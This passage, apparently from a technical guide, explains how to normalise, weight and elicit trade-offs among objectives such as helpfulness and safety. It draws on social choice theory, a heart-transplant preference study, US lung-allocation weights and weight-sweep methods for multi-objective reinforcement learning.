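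In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) defend another common unit, which the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881: the smallest difference a person can notice. Psychologists often define this as the difference that people detect 75% of the time. The unit has some appeal for comparing people, since a task that one person barely notices may exhaust another. It works less well for comparing objectives, because raters' difficulty in noticing harm is no reason to care less about it. If raters can detect a difference of 1 point in helpfulness but only 3 points in safety, equal weights make a point of helpfulness worth 3 points of safety and select A, which has no safety.

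### How an option nobody chooses can change the choice

Suppose we add a fifth policy, F, which scores −10 on helpfulness and 10.5 on safety. F misleads its users, so its helpfulness is negative, but it is slightly safer than D. Equal weights do not select F under any of the three methods, but adding F doubles the range of helpfulness from 10 to 20, while the range of safety grows only from 10 to 10.5. The table shows the effect on the equal-weight sums after range normalisation.

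| Policy | Sum without F | Helpfulness with F | Safety with F | Sum with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B (8, 5) | **0.65** | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| C (5, 6) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| D (0, 10) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | **0.73** |
| F (−10, 10.5) | – | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The choice moves from B to D because a point of helpfulness is now worth 10.5/20, or 0.525, points of safety, which is below the 0.625 at which B and D tie. Scaling by the standard deviation also changes the choice to D, because adding F lowers the value of a helpfulness point from 0.95 to 0.53 safety points. With fixed reference points, that value stays at 1 and B still wins.

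A designer can keep the observed range and correct the weights instead. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* states that, other things being equal, an objective with a larger range in the current set of options should have a larger weight. After F is added, the weights should therefore be in the ratio 20 to 10.5, so w = 0.66 and B wins again. The UK Government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls this swing weighting, because it accounts for the swing from the worst option to the best on each criterion. People often ignore the range when asked only how important an objective is.

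Another weakness of the standard deviation is that it depends on how many similar policies are on the list. If a training run saves 24 nearly identical versions each of B and C, but only one each of A and D, the rate falls to 0.62 and D wins. Copies don't affect the range. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* uses insensitivity to such copying as one of the properties for comparing normalisations.

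Normalising causes the most trouble when it is redone for every decision. When only two policies are available, the better score on each objective becomes 1 and the worse score becomes 0, however far apart they were. With equal weights, each policy's total then depends only on the number of objectives on which it is ahead. In a choice between A and B alone, the two tie, although A is only 2 points more helpful and B is 5 points safer.

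With three objectives, this can make the choices cyclic. Suppose policy P scores (3, 1, 2), Q scores (2, 3, 1) and R scores (1, 2, 3). P beats Q on two of the three objectives, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every method of this kind leads to such cycles when applied separately to each set of options. It recommends a single scale for all the decisions a person might face, though it notes that such a scale is much harder to work out.

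### Relative utilitarianism

Economists face the same problem when they add up people's utilities. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and society all maximise expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities (Brandl 2020, *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*). The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A person's choices between lotteries don't fix the unit of their utility, so the weights have no meaning until someone chooses the units.

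One solution is to rescale each person's utility so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then add up the results. This is range normalisation with equal weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining people's preferences. Arrow had shown that no rule can meet all of the original conditions.

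The condition they weakened most is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two, which excludes how strongly people feel. Peitler and Schlag (2023) repeat an example by Pearce in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Four of five children prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. Based on the rankings alone, x looks better by four to one. To see how little the four have at stake, one has to compare x and y with another outcome, such as one in which one of the four dies.

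In a more abstract example from Brandl, one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α, so the third option is a compromise. Arrow's condition requires society to rank the three options in the same order whether α is 0.01 or 0.99. Relative utilitarianism ranks the compromise last if α is below 0.5 and first if it is above.

Dhillon and Mertens's replacement condition requires only that redundant options be ignored. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. With objectives in place of people, C is redundant in the four-policy example because choosing A with probability 7/30, B with probability 1/3 and D with probability 13/30 gives the same expected scores, (5, 6). Adding or removing C therefore never changes the range. F is not redundant, because no mixture of the other policies has negative helpfulness,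 so under this weaker condition adding a policy like F can still change whether B is chosen.

Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems that clarify the designer's options. They point out that besides independence, Arrow assumed without stating it that removing an option from the menu must not change the ranking of the rest. A designer who keeps independence but relaxes this menu condition has to take the scale from the options on the menu, so adding F can change the choice. A designer who keeps the menu condition but relaxes independence has to take the scale from all possible options, including those not currently available, so F has the same effect on the scale whether or not anyone offers it. Peitler and Schlag warn that if planners could pick the reference set themselves, they could justify nearly any decision.

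*Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds that if a normalisation selects Pareto-optimal outcomes and gives no single utility function complete control, it cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives. These results apply to scales based only on people's preferences. A designer who knows what a point of helpfulness and a point of safety mean in practice has more information. With fixed reference points, the comparison of B with D depends only on their scores.

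Relative utilitarianism supports equal weights for objectives only if we also assume that the objectives should be treated alike. Karni and Weymark (2023), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state that treating people's 0–1 scales as comparable is a moral judgement, since nothing in people's preferences rules out doubling one person's scale. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, consider the rate at which a planner would trade one person's chance of getting their best option instead of their worst against another person's chance. They assume that this rate depends only on the two people's preferences, and that it does not change when people change their minds about redundant options. It follows that each person has a fixed weight on the 0–1 scale. They make the weights equal by further assuming that the planner treats everyone alike.

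That last assumption is appealing for people, but there is no reason to apply it to objectives. Without it, the argument supports using a 0–1 scale, and the designer still has to choose the weights.

### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose a designer measures safety with two graders, one for harmful content and one for compliance with the safety rules, and the graders agree on every policy's score. Equal weights on helpfulness and the two graders give safety two thirds of the total weight, which is the same as setting w = 1/3, although the designer may think the three numbers are being treated equally. A point of helpfulness is then worth half a point of safety, and D wins with 6.67 to B's 6.00.

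Splitting an objective into parts need not change how much it counts. If safety is the sum of two parts that each run from 0 to 5, giving each part the weight that safety had leaves every policy's total unchanged. But if the designer normalises each part to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the same weights, each part counts as much as the whole of safety would if it were normalised to that range. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* lists as a desirable property that the result should not depend on how the utilities are divided. Normalising safety as a whole and then splitting it, with each part keeping safety's full weight, satisfies this requirement.

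Objectives that merely correlate cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the designer adds user ratings and repeat visits to the original two objectives, and across the available policies each new objective rises by 0.8 points for every point of helpfulness. With equal weights on all four, a point of helpfulness adds 2.6 points to the total reward, while a point of safety adds 1. This is just above the rate of 2.5 at which A overtakes B, so the system ends up with A, the policy that has no safety.

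An objective isn't redundant just because it correlates with another. Harm to users and harm to bystanders may rise and fall together, but both matter. A reasonable test is whether the designer would still care about changes in the second objective if the first stayed the same. If so, the second deserves its own weight. If the designer values repeat visits only as a sign of helpfulness, the two should share the weight given to helpfulness.

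### Random weights on arbitrary scales

A designer who can't decide on weights might try many random sets and see whether the result holds. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, presents and criticises a simulation that did this. The simulation compares an economic planner with two kinds of market by adding up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, corruption, price volatility and environmental damage. It drew 25 sets of random weights from a distribution that favours no component, then raised the weights on rights violations and unmet essential demand if they were low. The planner beat the stronger market in all 15 simulated economies under every set of weights, with an average loss of about 0.10 against 0.27.

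Fernández Salguero objects that the components have arbitrary scales, and that random weights do not solve this. Random weights represent different opinions about how much each component matters, but they all multiply values on the same arbitrary scales. If one component varies between 0 and 1 and another only between 0 and 0.05, the first has twenty times as much influence on average, even if the program draws both weights from the same distribution.

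The losses also overlap. One is the average unmet demand across essential sectors and another is the average across all 150 sectors, so a shortage in an essential sector counts in both. With 18 essential sectors, the minimum in the simulation, and equal weights on the two averages, a shortage in one essential sector counts 9.3 times as much as the same shortage elsewhere. Giving essential goods priority is sensible, but this figure comes from the number of sectors, not from anyone's judgement of how much more essential goods matter.

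Even the minimum weights don't work as intended. The program raises the two protected weights to at least 0.12 and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If both start at 0.05, raising them brings the total to 1.14, and rescaling then reduces each to about 0.105, which is below the minimum.

A simpler way to find out whether the scales matter is to compare the planner and the market on each of the eleven components separately. The planner wins under every weighting only if its loss is lower on all eleven, and changing the units cannot affect that comparison. If its loss is higher on even one, some weights favour the market. Fernández Salguero recommends reporting any such dominance and mapping which weights favour which institution. The comparison on rights would still be uninformative, because the program sets the planner's rights violations to zero by assumption.

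### Fixing the scales before the weights

The designer should first choose units whose meaning doesn't depend on which policies are available. In the four-policy example, a point of helpfulness might stand for 1,000 more users a day who get what they came for, and a point of safety for one fewer harmful answer a day. The reference points should be levels the designer can describe, such as the performance of the current system, and should stay fixed when the list of policies changes.

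The next step is to write each weight in words as a trade-off rate, which *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) calls a value trade-off. With the units above, equal weights mean that preventing one harmful answer is worth as much as helping 1,000 more users. People untrained in optimisation can disagree with that sentence, but they could hardly disagree with "w = 0.5". Writing out the rates also makes double counting easier to spot, because two of the sentences will describe the same benefit.

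Finally, the designer should recompute the choice under two other normalisations, such as the observed range and the standard deviation, with the same nominal weights. With the original four policies, all three methods select B. With F on the list, the fixed scale selects B and the other two select D. This disagreement shows which trade-off the designer needs to think about, but the two-to-one majority is not evidence that D is better. Range normalisation has raised the value of preventing one harmful answer from 1,000 helped users to about 1,900, which is above the 1,600 at which B and D tie. A designer who would give up more than 1,600 helped users to prevent one harmful answer should choose D, and one who would give up between 400 and 1,600 should choose B, with or without F.

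## Obtaining the weights from people

Once a designer has fixed the scales, someone must decide how many helped users one prevented harmful answer is worth. Few people have put a number on this trade-off. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, agree with Roijers and colleagues that comparing solutions is easier than stating trade-offs. Methods for obtaining weights, which decision analysts call elicitation methods, range from asking people for numbers to asking them only for choices.

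### Direct rating and swing weighting

In direct rating, people divide 100 points among the objectives by importance, and the shares become the weights. This takes a minute, but "importance" has no units. Someone who gives safety 70 points and helpfulness 30 has set w = 0.3, which selects D in the four-policy example. But they may have been thinking about safety in general rather than weighing ten harmful answers a day against 10,000 helped users.

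Swing weighting asks about specific changes:

1. The designer describes an imaginary policy with the worst level of every objective, here (0, 0).
2. The person says which objective they would most like to raise to its best level. That change gets 100 points.
3. The person rates the corresponding change in each other objective against it.
4. The designer divides each rating by the size of the change, which gives a value per unit, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

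Suppose the person gives 100 points to preventing ten harmful answers a day and 80 to helping 10,000 more users. Each change covers 10 units, so dividing points by units gives a weight of 10 for preventing harm and 8 for helpfulness. Then w is 8/18, or about 0.44, which selects B. If the helpfulness change had covered only 5,000 users, a consistent person would have given it 40 points, and dividing by 5 units would have given the same weight of 8.

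### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1977, a person compares two objectives at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose we add speed as a third objective, and someone rates safety over helpfulness at 2, helpfulness over speed at 4 and safety over speed at 5. Each rating fills one cell of a matrix, and its reciprocal fills the matching cell across the diagonal.

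| | Safety | Helpfulness | Speed | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.15 | 0.57 |
| Helpfulness | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| Speed | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the row's product, and dividing by the total of the three means gives the weights. (Saaty's own method uses the matrix's main eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three objectives.)

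The answers are slightly inconsistent. If safety is twice as important as helpfulness, and helpfulness four times as important as speed, safety should be eight times as important as speed, not five. To measure the inconsistency, one multiplies the matrix by the column of weights and divides each result by the weight for that row. Perfectly consistent answers would give 3, the number of objectives, and these give 3.025. The consistency index is the excess over 3 divided by one less than the number of objectives, or 0.012. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for matrices filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of 0.02. By Saaty's rule of thumb, any ratio below 0.1 is acceptable. If the person had called safety and speed equally important, the ratio would have been 0.43, and they would have had to reconsider their answers.

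Passing this check doesn't mean that the weights are right. Someone who answers 1 to every question gets a perfect consistency ratio of zero. The method also lets answers about one objective affect the trade-off between two others. Suppose the four policies are equally fast, so that only the ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight matters. The person rated safety over helpfulness at 2, but the answers about speed pull the ratio down to 1.71. These answers pass the check easily and give w = 0.369, which selects D. If the person had rated safety over speed at 4 instead of 5, the answers would also have passed easily, but the ratio would have been 1.59 and w = 0.386, which selects B.

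### Choices between outcomes

The designer can also show people two outcomes and ask which they prefer. If a weighted sum describes their preferences, someone who prefers B to D must have a w above 5/13 (about 0.385), where the two tie. If the same person prefers B to A, w must also be below 5/7. B scores highest at every weight in that range, so a designer who only has to choose among these four policies can stop after two questions. A designer who wants a more precise weight can ask about A and C, which tie at 6/11, and then about invented outcomes that tie at a weight inside the remaining range.

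Some people will prefer C to both B and D, and no weight is consistent with that preference. A method that discards every weight contradicting an answer will then have none left. This could be useful to know, since it may mean the designer should use a constraint instead. But a careless answer can also eliminate every weight, which is why Defresne and colleagues reject exact cutting methods.

They use the Bradley–Terry model instead, which sets the probability of choosing one outcome over another at 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the first outcome's weighted sum minus the second's. After each answer, the method shifts the weights towards the objectives on which the chosen outcome was better, and shifts them further if the answer was unexpected. At w = 0.5, the model gives an 82% chance that B is chosen over D, so that choice hardly moves the weights. At w = 0.2, the chance is only 8%, and the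 same choice moves them five times as far. The method can handle mistaken answers, but it also treats a settled preference for C as a mistake. A designer who uses it should therefore hold out some answers and check whether the weights predict them.

Defresne and colleagues also made the questions quicker to generate. Their method prepares a pool of solutions in advance, keeps several estimates of the weights, and selects questions about high-scoring solutions on which the estimates disagree. In tests on configuring computers and planning routes, it needed fewer questions than earlier methods and found better solutions.

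### How many questions are needed

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove that any method needs at least some constant times d log(1/ε) questions to guarantee an error of at most ε, where d is the number of objectives. The error is the largest difference between the true and estimated weighted sums of any outcome of length 1.

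They prove this by counting the possible patterns of answers. One can choose about (1/ε)^(d−1) weight vectors, up to a constant factor, so far apart that no single estimate is accurate enough for two of them. Each question has three possible answers (the first outcome, the second, or a tie), so Q questions produce at most 3^Q patterns. Two weight vectors that led to the same pattern would get the same estimate, which would not be accurate enough for at least one of them. So 3^Q must be at least the number of vectors, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

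With six objectives and an error of 0.05, this comes to about 14 questions if we ignore the constant. Halving the error adds about three more. But Zilberstein and colleagues show that if we assume only that more of an objective is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

### The heart-transplant study

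Zilberstein and colleagues used people's choices between outcomes to learn what they want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. They chose six objectives with clinical experts: years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. The two groups are patients from poor communities and patients whose blood type or antibodies make a match harder to find.

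Their algorithm has two phases. In the first, which lasts up to 30 questions, it tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far, and each question cuts through the centre of this set. The set shrinks quickly at first, but progress can stall before the weights are precise enough.

The second phase guarantees the required accuracy if the person's answers contain no errors. It works with millions of imaginary outcomes spread over part of a sphere. As on the quarter circle discussed earlier, the best outcome on a sphere has scores in the same proportion as the weights, so finding a person's favourite outcome reveals their weights. The algorithm draws a random sample of outcomes, has the person rank them through pairwise choices, discards every outcome that this ranking shows to be no better than the sample's best, and repeats the process with the rest. The answers from the first phase let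 it discard many outcomes without asking about them. In simulations, the two-phase method needed about as few questions as an algorithm by Ge and colleagues, and had 30% less error when answers were noisy.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, 14 of them with doctorates. Each question showed the results of two imaginary national transplant systems. In one example, the second system had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 95 fewer transplants. Participants could choose one system or answer that the two were too close to call. They needed 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, so the results cover only the half or so of a highly educated group who finished.

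Each participant then answered ten further questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers. Thirteen participants had also explained their earlier choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these choices and explanations to three language models to see whether people had reasons that a weighted sum misses. The weights predicted 82.3% of these participants' test answers. The best language model predicted 73.1%, or 79.2% when it also received the learned weights. The smaller gap is four answers out of 130, so the study gives no reason to abandon the weighted sum but doesn't show that it is better. At least two of the three language models were small, and a stronger model might do better.

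On average, participants put a weight of 0.37 on years of life gained, 0.28 on survival while waiting, 0.12 on the overall transplant rate, 0.10 and 0.09 on the two disadvantaged groups, and 0.04 on distance. They disagreed a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for the weight on waiting-list survival. (The simple average is one of several ways to combine people's weights, which a later section compares.)

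Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted sum and tested it in a simulator on data from April to December 2019. The last column of the table gives the competitive ratio, which is the policy's weighted sum divided by that of the best allocation possible with perfect knowledge of the future.

| Policy | Life years gained per heart | Transplant rate, poor communities | Miles per heart | Weighted sum | Competitive ratio |
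|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.308 | 0.66 |
| Most life years first | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.430 | 0.92 |
| Optimised for the weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.441 | 0.95 |
| Perfect foresight | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 0.466 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy does better than the current one on every objective except distance. But giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years, without using the survey's weights, achieves over 90% of the rise in the weighted sum. Compared with that policy, the weights mainly make the distribution fairer and slightly reduce the years of life gained. The simulator measures years of life with statistical predictions, and both new policies use such predictions to choose patients, so errors in the predictions may make those policies look better than they are.

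The competitive ratios also need careful interpretation, because they depend on where the scales start. Subtracting 0.2 from every weighted sum would keep the policies in the same order but lower the current policy's ratio from 0.66 to 0.41.

### Asking about patients or about results

Earlier surveys on organ allocation mostly asked which patient, or which characteristic of a patient, should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends, because a rule for ranking patients is a means to results such as fewer deaths. They argue that people should say what the system ought to achieve and let an optimiser work out the rule, since few people can predict how changing the rule would affect the whole system. Weights on results can also be reused when donors, patients or treatments change.

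The US system for allocating lungs is the main example of the older approach. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, gives each candidate a score out of 100 by adding up weighted attributes such as medical urgency. UNOS, which developed the system, says it inferred the weights implicit in the old rules from thousands of past allocations, and also used AHP to ask people what the weights should be. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part in the AHP survey, mostly transplant professionals and patients. They spent an average of eight minutes on it, or about half a minute per comparison.

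The table compares the inferred weights, the survey results and the official weights, all in percent. The survey figures count six groups of participants equally.

| Attribute | Inferred from old rules | AHP survey | Official from 2023 | Official from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Age (priority for children) | 4 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
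| Biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Earlier living donor | – | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Distance | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The lung committee used the survey only as a starting point. According to OPTN (2021), it gave survival before and after transplant 25% each because most participants thought them equally important, and because that split saved the most lives among the options simulated. Raising the weight for children above 20% barely improved their simulated transplant rates. The committee gave blood type 5% because a weight above 10% risked leaving patients with easier-to-match blood types worse off than the rest. It also gave 5% to people who had once donated an organ, although the survey favoured about 12%, because such patients are extremely rare in lung transplantation and a higher weight would have taken points from other attributes. The committee also checked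 "exchange rates", meaning how much of one attribute makes up for a given change in another (OPTN, 2020).

So the committee did consider system-level results, but it used them to adjust weights on patients' attributes. This approach has some advantages. Doctors and patients can judge whether one candidate should come before another, and anyone can recalculate a published score, whereas the optimised heart policy relies on a neural network. Some reasons for giving a patient priority also barely affect national statistics. For example, a person who once donated an organ may deserve priority in return, but an optimiser that uses only those statistics will ignore this. The trade magazine RT reports that the most urgent 5% of patients were three times less likely to die waiting under the new lung score than under the system before 2017. That comparison covers all the changes to the rules over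 those years, so we can't tell from it how good the weights were.

The example of blood type in lung allocation supports asking people about results. The OPTN committee wanted to equalise access, and simulations had suggested that a 5% weight on blood type would do so. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha recounts that transplant rates for patients with blood type O fell unexpectedly after the new score began in March 2023. OPTN changed the points for blood type that September.

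Asking about results seems better for objectives that are totals, such as deaths and years of life. Questions about individual patients are still necessary where people think someone has a claim of their own.

### Ranges, splitting and equalising

People's tendency to ignore ranges can change which policy is selected. In the swing-weighting example, helping 10,000 more users got 80 points. If the change covered only 2,500 users and the person still gave it 80, a point of helpfulness would be worth 32 and a point of safety 10. That makes w = 0.76 and selects policy A, which has no safety.

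In the lung score, the weight on distance depended heavily on the range of distances compared. Alcorn notes that the 81% weight comes from comparing a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be further than a lung could feasibly travel. With less extreme distances, the weight was far lower. The survey also asked about surviving at least one year after a transplant, and one participant commented that they would vote differently for longer-term outcomes. The official score uses expected survival over five years, so people's answers about one-year survival helped set the weight on a longer-term outcome.

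The 2026 change had a similar problem. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the board raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure, because hospitals and organ agencies were increasingly bypassing the official order of candidates. The board cut all the other weights in proportion, which keeps the trade-off rates among them the same, but it also replaced the scale that turns distance into points. By the published formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles away used to score about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away, and now scores 9 points less. The penalty for those 600 miles therefore rose about sevenfold, although the weight rose only by half. Several people who objected to the change wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed it.

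Equalising is the tendency to spread weights too evenly. With six attributes, equal weights would be 16.7% each, and the lung survey's averages all fell between 10% and 22%. In the heart study, where participants made choices instead of stating weights, the averages ranged from 4% to 37%. This difference is consistent with people equalising when they state weights, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the two studies asked different people about different things.

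A person who states weights closer to equal than their true ones will also give an objective more weight when it is split into parts. Suppose someone's true weight on helpfulness is 0.45, and they always state weights halfway between their true weights and equal ones. With two objectives, they put 0.475 on helpfulness and get B. If the designer splits safety into three parts, equal weights would be 0.25 each, so they put 0.35 on helpfulness and 0.65 on the three parts of safety together, and get D. A designer can test for this by asking some people about the whole objective and others about its parts.

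Choosing between outcomes avoids some of these problems because people see the actual amounts, but they can still overlook an objective. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that learn from human demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. Their method infers from the demonstrations which features the person neglected. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements that differ in those features, and tells them to concentrate on those features. In simulations, starting from this diagnosis beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with real users, diagnosing the neglected features and telling people to concentrate on them each helped, and doing both helped more.

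A drawback of the explanations is that if the person ignores everything except distance to people, the answer shows that more distance is better, but not how much of a detour it is worth. To learn the trade-off rate, the robot also needs to ask questions in which the neglected feature trades off against another.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

In the methods so far, the designer knows how every outcome scores on every objective, but not the weights. When people compare chatbot answers or robot movements, those scores may not exist, in which case the learner has to infer the objectives as well as the weights.

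Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, analyse the case where people can say that one option is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, a clear preference becomes more likely as the total gain over all objectives grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the gains become more uneven, measured by their standard deviation. The designer needs to know the number of objectives but not the scores.

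Drago and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons determine the sum of the objectives but not how large the conflicts between them are, or which objective is which. The learner can therefore always find the policy that is best at equal weights. Compared with D, for example, B gains 8 points of helpfulness and loses 5 of safety. If B instead gained 8 points of safety and lost 5 of helpfulness, the total and the spread would be the same, so people would be expected to answer the same way. With two objectives, this ambiguity does little harm because the designer can usually tell which is which from a few examples.

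With three objectives, the learner may mix them in infinitely many ways. For example, a gain of 3 on one objective and nothing on the others has the same total and standard deviation as a loss of 1 on that objective and gains of 2 on the other two. A learner could therefore fit every answer perfectly with "objectives" that are mixtures of the true ones, some of them with negative weights.

Despite this, weights on the learned objectives often still lead to Pareto-optimal policies. With two objectives, any positive weights do. With three, the theorem guarantees this for weights whose distance from equal weights, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is less than 1/√6, or about 0.41. The guarantee covers weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which are 0.36 away, but not (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which are 0.45 away. In the example with a gain of 3, putting all the weight on the first learned objective amounts to weights of −1/3,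 2/3 and 2/3 on the true objectives, which rewards making one of them worse. Even then, no other policy can improve all three objectives at once by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With more objectives, the guarantee covers a smaller region around equal weights.

These results assume that the learner has matched people's answers exactly. This is difficult in practice because, as Drago and colleagues also prove, fitting any model of this kind with two or more objectives is a non-convex problem. Training can therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best one, and their bound on the resulting error grows with the share of "incomparable" answers.

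A Pareto guarantee also gives the designer little control. With three learned objectives, the designer may get a Pareto-optimal policy without knowing which trade-off it makes. One remedy is to ask people about each named objective separately. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead give a person a set of weights and ask which of two behaviours is better under them. The system can then learn how to behave for any weights, but someone still has to choose which to use.

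### How accurate the weights have to be

An error in w doesn't change which outcome is chosen if the estimate and the true value lie between the same two thresholds, but near 5/13 an error of 0.01 can lead to D being chosen instead of B. Even that mistake matters little by the person's own weights, because B and D have nearly equal scores there.

More generally, if the weighted sum of every outcome is accurate to within ε, the selected outcome is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But this is only reassuring if the weighted sum describes what the person wants well. Someone who needs the system to be at least moderately helpful would not regard B and D as nearly tied. So when an estimated weight is close to a threshold, showing the person the outcomes on either side and letting them choose is better than refining the weight further.

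Sometimes the designer can't ask any more questions and knows only a range for w. One option is minimax regret, which Zilberstein and colleagues discuss as an alternative to learning the weights precisely. A policy's regret at a given weight is the gap between its weighted sum and the best available one. The designer picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose w could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7. The largest regret always occurs at one end of the range, so two columns are enough:

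| Policy | Regret at w = 0.1 | Regret at w = 0.7 | Larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| B | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.1 | 1.8 | **3.1** |
| D | 0.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The rule selects C, which is not the best policy under any single weight but is never very far behind the best. If the system may choose at random between B and D, choosing B slightly more often does even better, with a largest regret of 1.9. Zilberstein and colleagues preferred to learn the weights because accurate weights remain useful when the available policies change, while a small regret among current policies is little evidence of a small regret among future ones.

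## Training with the weights and checking what they produce

Even when the weights are accurate, the training algorithm may fail to find the best policy, or it may rescale the rewards so that the effective weights differ from the ones the designer chose. A single run rarely reveals either problem, because in real problems nobody has a table of all the policies to check the result against. Designers therefore often train with several sets of weights and compare the results.

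### Sweeping the weights

The obvious approach is to try evenly spaced weights. In the four-policy example, training at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 takes eleven runs and finds D four times, B four times and A three times. These three outcomes include a winner for every w, so they form what Hayes and colleagues call a convex coverage set. But the designer can't tell from the sweep whether it missed a winner. If C's safety score were 6.9, for example, C would win only in a narrow range of w that the sweep skips.

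Optimistic linear support uses the outcomes found so far to choose the next weight. As *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, it solves a series of ordinary problems with a single reward, so any standard training method can do the work inside it. On the four-policy example, it starts like the search for corners described earlier, but it also decides which weight to try first:

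1. Training at the two extreme weights gives A and D, and training at w = 1/2, where they tie, gives B. The best known policy now changes at 5/13 and 5/7. These are the corner weights, and they go into a queue.
2. The method works out how much each of them could still gain. The first three runs showed that no policy scores above 10 on helpfulness, above 10 on safety, or above 13 on the two together. At w = 5/13, the best conceivable outcome is therefore (3, 10), which is worth 7.31, or 1.15 more than the best known sum. At w = 5/7 it is (10, 3), worth 8.00, a possible gain of 0.86. So 5/13 goes first.
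3. Neither run finds anything better, the queue is empty, and the search ends.

The estimates in step 2 are optimistic because outcomes such as (3, 10) may not exist. The search takes five runs instead of eleven. It also shows that no other weight would produce anything better, because the largest possible improvement always lies at a corner weight, a theorem by Roijers that *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates. If C's safety score were 6.9, the run at 5/13 would find C.

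*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a search of this kind ends after finitely many runs if each run returns the best policy for its weights. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022), a version of the method needed 13 rounds on Deep Sea Treasure before its trained policies covered every weight.

Each run has to succeed, because one failure can hide an option. If the run at w = 1/2 fails and returns A again, the queue is empty and the designer concludes that A and D are the only options, which misses B. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that with neural networks, nobody can bound how far a run falls short. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a deep-learning version that ranks the corner weights by their distance from an assumed upper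 bound, so the ranking is only a guide to which weight to try next.

### Spacing the outcomes evenly

Evenly spaced weights can also give unevenly spaced outcomes. On the quarter circle, the weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give outcomes 3.2 apart near the ends of the front and 4.6 apart in the middle. On other fronts, the gaps can differ by a factor of ten or more.

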